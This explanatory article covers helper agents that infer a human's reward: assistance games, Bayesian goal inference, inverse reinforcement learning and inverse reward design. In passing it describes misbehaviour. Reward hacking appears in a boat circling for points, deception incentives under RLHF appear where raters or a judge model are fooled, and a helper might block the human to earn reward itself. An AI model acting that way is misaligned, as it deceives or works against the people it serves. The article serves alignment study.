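# Helper agents that infer a human's reward, from grid worlds to three-dimensional games

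## What a helper agent knows and what it must find out

A helper agent is an artificial agent that works with a person towards a goal that only the person knows at the start. It has to infer the goal from what the person does, and start helping before it is sure. Researchers have mostly built such agents for small simulated worlds, such as flat grids with around ten possible goals, where a human wants to collect lemons or gemstones. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved the problem into a three-dimensional building game based on Minecraft and tested their helper with real people.

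One scene from Laidlaw and colleagues' game shows most of the helper's difficulty. The player sees the plan of a house as a transparent overlay on the screen. The helper can see the blocks and the player's actions, but not the plan. When the player marks out the edge of a foundation, the helper has to decide whether to dig out the middle. The pair gains one point for each block placed or broken correctly and loses one for each mistake. A helper that is 90 per cent sure a block has to go can therefore expect to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points by breaking it. At 40 per cent, it can expect to lose 0.2 points, so doing nothing is better. In the experiment, the helper dug out the middle. Digging a foundation requires very little knowledge of the plan, as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, but the final decorations depend on details that the outline doesn't show.

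### The vocabulary

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by collecting rewards, has exact terms for this. The *state* is a full description of the world at one moment. In the building game, it specifies which block fills each cell of the grid, where the two players stand and what they carry. An *action* is anything a player can do in one step, such as moving, placing a block, breaking one or doing nothing. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each step. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less; at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards over the whole episode, so a good helper spends time on actions that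 earn nothing by themselves, such as walking, which usually makes up more than half of a helper's actions in the building game.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, a reward function, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent can't see part of the state, so its past observations matter. Suppose a half-built house has no north wall. If the player has just torn one down, the plan probably has no wall there. If nobody has built on that side yet, the missing wall is only weak evidence about the plan. The house looks the same in both cases, but the right action may differ, so the agent needs a memory, or at least a running summary, of what it has seen. The usual summary is a *belief*, a probability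 distribution over the hidden part of the state.

### The assistance game

An assistance game is a problem of this kind with two players in it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave what has become the standard definition, and their title, shortened to CIRL, is also in use as a name for the game. It consists of:

- a set of world states $S$;
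- two sets of actions, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the helper (R for "robot");
- probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ for the next state, given the current one and both actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters $\theta$, each of which encodes one thing the human might want, such as one plan of a house;
- a single reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ for both players;
- a prior distribution $P_0(s, \theta)$ over starting states and reward parameters;
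- a discount factor $\gamma$.

Each game begins with a starting state and a $\theta$ drawn at random from the prior. Only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, both players observe the state, act, and receive the same reward. The order of moves varies between papers. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), the human moves first, so the helper can react within the same step. The human's policy $\pi_H$ can depend on the state and on $\theta$, while the helper's policy $\pi_R$ can depend only on the history of states and actions so far. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, that history contains no scores, so the helper cannot find the plan by placing blocks at random and watching the score.

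The quality of a pair of policies is its joint expected return:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

The expectation covers the draw of $\theta$ and everything that happens afterwards. $J$ therefore measures a helper's average performance over all the goals a human might have, weighted by the prior, so a helper with a high $J$ can still do badly for someone with an unusual goal. Achieving the best possible pair of policies would also require the two players to agree on a joint plan before the human learns $\theta$, which real people don't do with software. A more practical target is the *best response*, the helper policy with the highest $J$ for one fixed human policy.

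Under the definition, the helper knows how the world works, which goals are possible, how likely each one is and exactly what each would reward. It doesn't know which goal the human has, $\theta$. Having only one unknown makes the mathematics manageable, but each of the assumptions behind it is open to challenge. If the true goal is missing from $\Theta$, no amount of evidence will lead the helper to it. The human may not know $\theta$ either. In a LessWrong retrospective, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher who worked on the problem calls the assumption that the human knows it "very weird" and gives the example of durian, a food that people can hardly judge before they have tried it. The definition also keeps $\theta$ fixed for the whole game, though people change their minds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan,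 Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this last assumption and lets the preference differ from round to round, provided that the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The helper in that paper also has more information, because it sees the reward after each round.

### Serving a preference without adopting it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older technique, infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. A simple way to build a helper would be to run IRL on a person's behaviour and have the machine pursue the inferred reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults with this approach.

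An obvious problem with a robot adopting the reward function it infers from a human is that it would want the same things for itself. If it inferred from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, it would want coffee too. The proposed remedy is to give the robot one fixed objective, to maximise reward for the human, and to let it learn more about what that involves. The human and the robot can still share a reward function, because $R$ takes the whole state as input, including who is holding the cup. This means $\theta$ can put a high value on coffee for the human and none on coffee for the robot.

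The reward also has to cover the results of both players' actions. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the helper only for its own actions, which made the training signal less noisy. They warn in a footnote that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the helper may earn more reward by preventing the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

A less obvious fault of IRL is that the robot only watches. Making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. It would be better for the person to explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, and for the robot to ask what the button with the steam symbol does or try making a cup itself, even if the result is undrinkable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the game to prove that acting as if the robot were absent is not, in general, the human's best choice.

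Separating watching from acting also hurts the helper. Once the human leaves, the robot gets no more evidence about $\theta$, so the best it can do is act on the average of the values its belief still allows. A helper that learns while it works can dig the foundation now and leave the roof until the player has started on it. It can also correct its own mistakes. In one episode of the building game, the helper built walls that were too tall. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the helper removed the rest. If the player had only given a demonstration at the start, the walls would have stayed too tall.

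### From hidden goals to a second player

The idea predates both of its current names. A 2007 conference paper by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues described assistance as a POMDP in which the hidden state is the person's goal, and Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the term *hidden-goal MDP* for such problems. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gave the full treatment, with experiments.

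In a hidden-goal MDP, a person picks a goal from a finite set, such as dishes to cook or folders to open, and then the person and the helper take turns acting. The model includes the person's policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ given goal $g$ and need not be optimal. After each human action, the helper multiplies the probability of every goal by $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ and rescales, so goals that make the action likely become more probable. It then uses the new probabilities to estimate how useful each of its own actions would be, including doing nothing.

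Fern and colleagues tried this on twelve computer science graduate students, who crossed a grid of 49 cells to fetch things like wood or gold. Every cell had four doors, and the helper could open one ahead of the person. Compared with the fewest actions needed without help, it saved 51 or 55 per cent, depending on how it estimated usefulness. This comparison, if anything, understates the benefit for people who take detours. A helper that opened doors at random would have saved about 25 per cent. A helper that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent, and could not have saved more because the person always opened the first door.

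In this game, however, a wrong door leaves the person no worse off than having no helper, so the helper never has a reason to hold back. For games in which a person accepts useful help and can ignore the rest, Fern and colleagues prove that a simple rule makes, on average, no more wrong offers than the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure in bits of how uncertain the goal is at the start. This is because each refusal rules out at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, the helper can make at most three wrong offers. The building game has about $10^{400}$ possible plans. If all of them were equally likely, the same formula would allow more than 1,300 mistakes, and each mistake in that game also loses a point. With so many possible plans, a helper has to use what houses have in common.

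Fern and colleagues treat the human as part of the environment, a source of actions that follow fixed habits. CIRL treats the human as a player who makes choices, so it can be used to study how a person should behave towards a helper that is still learning. Hadfield-Menell uses "assistance game" as the wider term, and in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP he described CIRL as a formalization of one class of such games. In practice the two views differ less, because Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human before they train the helper, which makes the human part of the helper's environment again.

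### Ratings and shared work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of turning a language model into an assistant, people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. In an assistance game, the human works in the same world as the helper, which infers the goal from that work rather than from ratings. RLHF also tends to judge one response at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages a model from asking clarifying questions, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac object that approval of single outputs tends to neglect their downstream effects.

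Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove an incentive for deception that RLHF can create when raters are fooled by an answer that only looks helpful. In an assistance game, the helper's reward depends on the true $\theta$, so fooling the human gains it nothing. This is true by definition, but in practice someone has to build the system that computes a trained helper's reward. In the building game, the simulator has the plan and counts the blocks, so there is nobody to fool. For chat assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest giving a second language model a written description of the task and having it judge whether the conversation got the task done. They claim only "less incentive for deception" for this setup, and a helper could still gain by misleading the judge. They also did not test the claim, since they did not measure deception and compared their helper only with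 ones trained by imitation, because RLHF does not fit the building game easily.

### What a helper is made of

RLHF became the default anyway. According to the LessWrong retrospective, this was because assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings. The definition suggests why they are hard to apply. Fern and colleagues named two obstacles in 2014, the lack of an accurate model of the person and the amount of computation required, and Laidlaw and colleagues named the same two in 2025.

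A helper therefore needs a way to infer $\theta$ from behaviour, a way to decide what to do while $\theta$ is still uncertain, and a model of the human that supports both. Its designers also need a measure of help, and their choice determines whose mistakes count. Fern and colleagues compare their helper with an all-knowing one that assists the same person, habits included, so the measure assesses only the helper. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use assistance regret, the shortfall against the best pair of policies that the human and helper could have followed in hindsight. A person who gives poor signals therefore worsens the score too.

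## Inferring a goal from a player's actions

A helper can learn from an action only if it can estimate how likely that action would be under each possible goal. Fern and colleagues' helper takes these probabilities from its model of the person. Without such a model, a helper usually assumes that the player mostly chooses well and computes which actions would be good choices for each goal.

### From values to beliefs

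The helper starts with a list of candidate goals $\theta$, each with a prior probability $b(\theta)$. For each goal, it computes the *optimal Q-value* $Q^*(s, a; \theta)$ of every action the player could take. This is the discounted reward the player can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing perfectly from then on. Suppose a gem lies three cells east of the player, a lemon lies three cells west, and reaching the wanted item earns one point. With a discount factor of 0.9, a step east is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ to a player who wants the gem. A step west is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, because it makes the trip two steps longer. For a player who wants the lemon, the values swap.

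The Boltzmann rule then turns values into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s, a; \theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s, a'; \theta))}$$

At $\beta = 0$ the player acts at random. As $\beta$ grows, the player takes the best actions more often, choosing evenly between ties. Because $\beta$ multiplies the values, its effect depends on the size of the rewards. A gem-seeker steps the right way 54 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 82 per cent of the time with $\beta = 10$.

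Once the player has acted, the helper updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying and rescaling as Fern and colleagues' helper does:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\, \pi(a \mid s, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\, \pi(a \mid s, \theta')}$$

Suppose a player wants either goal A or goal B and can take one of two actions. The first action is worth 1 under A and 0 under B, and the second is worth 0 under A and 1 under B. At $\beta = 1$, a player who wants A takes the first action with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.73$, while a player who wants B takes it with probability 0.27. If the helper initially considers the goals equally likely and sees the first action once, its belief in A rises to 0.73. At $\beta = 3$, the same observation raises it to 0.95. If the helper sees the first action twice, its belief in A rises to 0.88 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.998 at $\beta = 3$.

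In this example the odds of A against B are $e^{\beta(n_A - n_B)}$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the actions that favour each goal. A helper that assumes $\beta = 1$ therefore needs three actions to become as sure as a helper that assumes $\beta = 3$ is after one. If an action is optimal under both goals, even a helper that assumes a perfect player can't be certain from it which goal the player has. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit the inference ceiling.

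### When the player slips

Suppose the player wants A but takes the second action by mistake. The helper with $\beta = 1$ then gives B a probability of 73 per cent, and the helper with $\beta = 3$ gives it 95 per cent. If helping with the right goal gains one point and helping with the wrong one loses five, acting is better than waiting only when the helper is more than 5/6, or 83 per cent, sure of the goal. The first helper therefore waits, while the second starts working towards the wrong goal. One correct action from the player brings either helper back to even odds, but by then the second may have done something that is hard to undo.

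Assuming too much rationality also makes a helper overconfident in general. A player whose true $\beta$ is 1 takes the wrong action 27 per cent of the time. After one action, a helper that assumes $\beta = 3$ assigns 95 per cent probability to the goal it infers, but is right only 73 per cent of the time. After two matching actions, it estimates its chance of error at about 1 in 400, while the true chance is about 1 in 8.

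The Boltzmann rule assumes that a player's mistakes are independent, but a player who misjudges a maze may take several wrong steps for the same reason. At $\beta = 3$, three wrong steps in the same direction lead the helper to favor the wrong goal at odds of more than 8,000 to 1. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites earlier work by Evans and colleagues in which repeated poor choices misled inference in this way.

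One alternative is to attribute a player's mistakes to their planning. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model a player who searches for a plan until a random budget runs out, carries out the partial plan, and searches again. Their program keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a plan, and gives more weight to those that match the player's actions. In one of their mazes, a player who wanted a blue gem set off with one key and had to come back for a second. The program first favoured a yellow gem, but switched to the blue one when the player turned back. A Boltzmann observer continued to favour the yellow gem, because its model of random action noise makes it fairly likely that a player will undo earlier steps.

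Eight people also guessed the player's goal in ten such episodes. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the program's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann observer's. This small pilot measured agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about a goal.

### Paths and whole reward functions

The two best-known probabilistic versions of IRL both use the exponential rule, but they apply it to different things. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to whole paths. They describe a path $\zeta$ by a list of feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and let $\theta$ hold a weight for each feature:

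$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many distributions over paths reproduce the average feature counts of the observed trips. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which has this form, because it adds no preference beyond what those averages require. The algorithm learns the weights by adjusting them until the counts expected under the current weights match the observed counts.

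In their example, three equally good roads lead from one place to another, and two of them share their first stretch. Under a rule for single actions, the driver first chooses between two equally good turns, so the separate road has a probability of 50 per cent and the other two have 25 per cent each. These percentages change for the return trip, although the roads are the same. Their rule for whole paths gives each road a probability of one third in both directions. A similar problem arises when a game offers several versions of the same action. To avoid it, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat block placements as the same action if they differ only by being shifted or rotated on the ground.

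Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the method's most likely route matched 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, compared with 77.3 per cent for the action rule and 72.4 per cent for a model that always picks the fastest route. The difference between the two exponential rules was small but statistically significant.

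The same model can infer where a driver is going. For each destination, it compares how good the remaining routes are with how good the routes were at the start, then multiplies the result by the destination's prior probability. In one example with five destinations, a taxi headed west, which made the three eastern destinations very unlikely. The taxi's direction hardly distinguished between the other two, so which of those was more likely depended on the prior.

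*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bayesian IRL; Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) keeps the rule for single actions but replaces the list of goals with all reward functions that assign a number to each state. The prior expresses what such functions usually look like. For a task with a clear goal, it can favour functions in which most states are worth little and a few are worth a lot. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions. The paper also proves that an agent that has to choose one policy under this distribution has the lowest average loss if it acts optimally for the mean reward function.

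Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that both methods assume a noisy expert who acts as if the helper were absent. In an assistance game, a helper making its best response to a human whose behavior is fixed in this way would update its belief as these methods do. If the player acts differently because the helper is watching, the helper's probabilities are wrong.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

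More observations reduce some kinds of uncertainty about the reward but not others. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged, so no observation can distinguish larger rewards from a proportionally larger $\beta$. This does little harm, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

It matters more when different goals lead to the same actions. In an example from Ramachandran and Amir, the expert's preferred action in one state leads back to that state 40 per cent of the time and to two other states 30 per cent of the time each. A high reward in any one of the three states would explain the choice. Watching the expert in other environments, where the three explanations predict different actions, can show which one is correct. A reward of zero everywhere cannot be ruled out this way if the observer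 assumes only that the expert is optimal, because it makes all behaviour optimal.

Armstrong and Mindermann identify a worse problem, which appears when the observer also doesn't know how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy, $\pi = p(R)$. The planner includes all of the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only $\pi$, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

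A player who digs out the foundation of a house may want the house and plan well, or she may want there to be no house and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would serve her. Both explanations predict the same block placements. The two-goal example has the same ambiguity. A helper that assumes $\beta = -1$, and so expects the player to prefer worse actions, assigns a probability of 73 per cent to B instead of A after the first action. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer complete knowledge of the person's policy from the start, so the ambiguity does not come from a shortage of data.

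Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the perverse player, because simplicity can't separate a reward function from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and reversing both adds almost nothing to that length. Some useless explanations are simpler still. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour. Another gives the player a point for whatever they do.

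They argue that a realistic account would have to be longer because it must describe human biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price people will pay for chocolate or wine. They offer this claim as a conjecture, and the results also require a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition. But the reversed reward does not depend on the conjecture, and it is the most troubling case because a helper that inferred it would work against the player at every step.

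### What extra assumptions can do

To infer the player's goal, the helper needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that it cannot learn from behaviour alone. One is the Boltzmann rule with a positive $\beta$, which rules out the perverse player by assuming that people tend towards what they want. A limited list of goals can serve as another. In Laidlaw and colleagues' building game, every candidate goal is a house plan, so the helper never considers that the player may not want a house.

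Other assumptions leave more room for human error. Evans and colleagues, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, infer specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model people as bounded planners who fail because planning is hard, so an observer can interpret a dead end as a failed attempt instead of a wish to fail. An observer can also look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls. She may want to win money and be judging the cards, or she may want her opponent to win and be judging his confidence. She makes the same call for either goal but reasons differently. To use that difference, the observer has to know what the parts of her reasoning refer to, and working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

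People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that these judgements vary between cultures, and even for one person when the order of the questions changes. A designer therefore has to choose the assumptions, and watching the player more closely won't show whether the choice was right.

### One planning problem per goal

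Even with good assumptions, the helper still has to compute $Q^*$. Each candidate goal rewards different things, so the helper must solve a separate planning problem for each one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much computation this takes by comparing their bounded planner with a Boltzmann observer in four small domains. The Boltzmann observer used value iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly recalculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The accuracy columns show how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the player's actions.

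| Domain | Goals | States | Boltzmann: set-up time | Boltzmann: accuracy | Bounded planner: set-up time | Bounded planner: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 2 s | 92% | 13 s | 67% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about $10^5$ | 3,326 s | 33% | 3 s | 74% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | about $10^5$ | 687 s | 56% | 21 s | 91% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | about $10^{30}$ | 18,038 s | 5% | 375 s | 87% |

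In the smallest domain, the Boltzmann observer was faster and more accurate than the bounded planner. In the largest, it spent five hours planning and then did no better than chance. The Boltzmann rule itself was not the main reason for this failure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran a second version of the Boltzmann observer. Unlike any real helper, this version knew in advance which states the player would visit and could concentrate its planning there. It ranked the true goal first more often than the bounded planner in all four domains, even though the bounded planner's own model had generated the test episodes that contained mistakes.

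The bounded planner saves time by extending a guessed plan only when the player's actions have gone beyond it. But it still needs a finite list of goals and at least one guess for each goal it considers. This works for a small grid with around ten goals, but the building game has $10^{400}$ plans. A computer that checked a million plans per second would need $10^{394}$ seconds to check them all.

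Bayesian IRL doesn't go through a list, but it has a similar problem. It explores the space of reward functions by taking small random steps, and it needs new Q-values for each function it tries. Ramachandran and Amir reduce the work by starting from the previous optimal policy, which usually needs only a small repair. Even so, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the basic method may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. Their solution is to work backwards. They explore possible Q-values and calculate the reward function that each set of values implies:

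$$R(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s', a')\right]$$

Going from Q-values to rewards takes a single step, whereas going from rewards to Q-values requires planning. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the same idea with a neural network that estimates a mean and an uncertainty for each Q-value. Their method, tested on two Atari games, is the first Bayesian IRL method shown to learn from raw pixels. It gains speed by approximating the true distribution with a bell-shaped one, and it learns from an expert's demonstrations rather than from a partner during a shared task.

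A helper in a large game also has to keep up with the player. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose a few likely goals and their probabilities in one pass. Laidlaw and colleagues train a network to predict rewards and the player's next actions without listing the plans.

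## Inferring the intended reward from a stated one

People can also give a machine a goal by writing down a reward function, as designers of reinforcement learning systems usually do. This function often differs from what they want. In one racing game, a boat went in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Researchers call the written function a *proxy reward* and this kind of failure *reward hacking*.

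*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a proxy reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the environment she had in mind. Inferring the intended reward from the proxy and that environment is the problem of *inverse reward design* (IRD). In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps made of dirt, grass and targets, and the robot does well. She never thought about lava, so whatever value her function gives it is an accident, and a robot that later encounters lava and takes the function literally may drive into it. A robot that knows which maps she used can work out that it would have behaved the same on them whether or not she minded lava.

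### How a proxy becomes evidence

As in Ziebart and colleagues' method, the reward for a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum, $w^\top \phi(\xi)$, of features such as the number of grass cells. The true weights $w$ play the part of $\theta$ in an assistance game. Alice writes down other weights, $\tilde w$, while thinking of a training environment $\tilde M$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the paths that a good but imperfect planner would take in $\tilde M$ if it pursued $\tilde w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then apply the Boltzmann rule to Alice's choice of proxy:

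$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}$$

The exponent scores the behaviour that the proxy produces by Alice's true weights. A proxy is therefore likely if it makes the robot do what she wants in the training environment, even if its numbers look nothing like her own. A larger $\beta$ means that the robot assumes she is better at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights, starting from a prior $P(w)$:

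$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

The normalizing term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums $\exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_v)$ over every proxy $v$ that Alice could have written, where $\phi_v$ is the vector of average features that $v$ would produce.

To see what this term does, suppose the training map has two routes to the target. One takes six steps on dirt, and the other takes four steps, three of them on grass. Each step reduces Alice's reward by one point, and if she minds grass, each grass cell reduces it by one more. She has only two proxies to choose from, one that sends the robot along the dirt and one that sends it across the grass, and $\beta = 1$.

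The dirt route is worth −6 to Alice whether or not she minds grass. The grass route is worth −7 if she minds grass and −4 if she doesn't. She writes the "dirt" proxy with probability $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-7}) = 0.73$ if she minds grass and $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-4}) = 0.12$ if she doesn't. If the robot initially considers both equally likely and then reads the "dirt" proxy, it should be 86 per cent sure that she minds. The numerator is $e^{-6}$ in both fractions, so all of the evidence comes from the denominator, which compares what Alice chose with what she could have chosen.

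Neither route contains lava, so changing the true weight of lava from −10 to +10 changes nothing in either fraction. The robot's belief about lava therefore does not change when it reads the proxy. This is true even if Alice's proxy includes a number for lava, because that number had no effect on the robot's behaviour in the environment she was thinking about.

### Two ways round the normalizing term

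In a realistic problem, Alice could have written infinitely many proxies, and the robot must solve a planning problem to find out what each one would make it do. It also needs a separate sum for every candidate $w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations.

One approach is to draw a limited number of proxies at random, plan for each, and add up only those. They found it helped to include the candidate $w$ itself in the sum, as a proxy that Alice could have written.

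The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths, using the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues. The robot solves the training environment with Alice's proxy and computes the average features of the resulting behaviour. It then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had given $\beta$ demonstrations with those features, where $\beta$ is larger if the robot trusts her more as a designer. This shortcut makes sense because, under the assumptions of IRD, a proxy carries information only about which behaviour is good in the training environment. With either approximation, a candidate reward doesn't become more likely just because it raises the reward of every path by the same amount.

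### Why a correct belief does not keep the robot out of the lava

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava can still drive into it. Suppose that on a new map the robot can reach the target in five steps, one of them on lava, or in nine steps on dirt. Each step has a reward of −1. The robot draws three sets of reward weights from its belief, which give a lava cell an additional reward of −10, 0 and +10. These average to zero, so the short route has an average total reward of −5, compared with −9 for the detour. A robot that maximizes expected reward plans for the mean reward function, as in Bayesian IRL, so it takes the lava route.

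Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use *risk-averse planning*, in which the robot picks the path that does best under the worst of the sampled weights. In the example, the worst case is −15 for the lava route and −9 for the detour, so the robot goes round. Their preferred version takes the worst case separately for each state $s$ along the path:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(s)$$

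This is more pessimistic than finding one worst set of weights for the whole path, but it proved much more reliable. The researchers suspect this is because the number of samples is limited. To find one worst set for the whole path, the robot needs a single sample that contains a bad value for every dangerous kind of terrain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose a robot is choosing between two actions, and the features happen to be coded so that the second action's are all zero. That action then scores zero whatever the weights are, and the robot will choose it unless every sampled reward function prefers the other. Coding the first action as zero would reverse this bias. One remedy is to give the starting position a value of zero, which makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. In preliminary tests, giving a value of zero to the average features from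 the training environment worked best, so that the robot falls back on behaviour resembling what Alice saw. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this result to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

### The Lavaland experiments

They tested the method in *Lavaland*, a grid in which the robot can move in four directions. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They compared how often the robot's path touched lava when it used each of the two IRD approximations and when it took the proxy literally.

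In two simple versions, the robot had features that directly identified the terrain. One tested for side effects and included a lava feature, which was always zero during training. The other tested for reward hacking and gave the robot two sensors whose readings matched for dirt, grass and targets. On the test map, one sensor registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. Because the readings had always matched in training, the robot could not tell from the proxy which sensor Alice cared about, and the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

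Two harder versions replaced each cell's terrain label with 50 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depended on the terrain. Nobody built a detector for lava. Alice's intended values were +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the experimenters used 1,000 examples of these three terrains to fit a linear function from the 50 numbers to the values. In the other, they trained a classifier to recognize the three terrains and attached the values to its output.

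Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the lava rates only in a bar chart, with an axis that runs to 40 per cent for the simple versions and 80 per cent for the harder ones. IRD reduced contact with lava in both simple versions, and the pattern was much the same when the proxy was a linear function of the raw numbers. All the methods did much worse with the classifier. It had to assign each lava cell to one of the three terrains it knew, so it had a fair chance of labelling at least one of them a target. Inference was also harder because the classifier's output is not a linear function of the raw numbers.

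The results for the simple versions may be somewhat too favorable, because the preliminary comparison used to select the planner involved the same two kinds of task. The designer was also simulated. In the simple versions, the proxy was chosen at random, and nobody tested whether real designers make the kinds of mistakes the Boltzmann rule predicts.

### What caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot which avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. Their experiment could not reveal this drawback because the only new terrain was harmful and they measured only contact with it, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly.

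Alice's proxy doesn't indicate whether new terrain is good or bad, so the helper's belief about it is symmetrical, and avoiding it is a decision about which mistake would be worse. In the building game from the first section, a helper that never touched unfamiliar parts of a house would make few mistakes but build little.

The right reward function may also be missing from the robot's candidates. If the robot described each terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour, probably no weighted sum of the three would come close to what Alice wants.

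### Asking the designer to choose

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the key to using IRD's uncertainty well would be asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward design into a series of such questions. Its example is a program that buys plane tickets. Alice wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward function until the program picks the best flight in the training set, a nonstop one for $7. Overnight flights never caused a problem in the training set, so she forgets to penalize them, and the program later buys one.

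IRD alone can't fix this, because the proxy shows only which training flight Alice likes best. In active IRD, she chooses between two reward functions, one leading to an overnight flight for $6 and the other to a daytime flight for $8. Neither flight is her favourite, but she chooses the function that leads to the daytime one, since saving $2 isn't worth flying at night. Her choice gives the program information about overnight flights that her final proxy could not have provided.

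The program can learn more from repeated choices from short lists than from a single choice from a long one. If the designer never errs, asking for the best of five proxies has five possible answers, while comparing them in pairs can reveal the whole ranking, which has 120 possibilities. Short lists also make the normalizing term easy to compute, because the sum covers only the options shown.

The program asks the question with the largest *expected information gain*, which is its uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward. The subtraction keeps the program from asking questions whose answers are unpredictable only because Alice would find it hard to choose.

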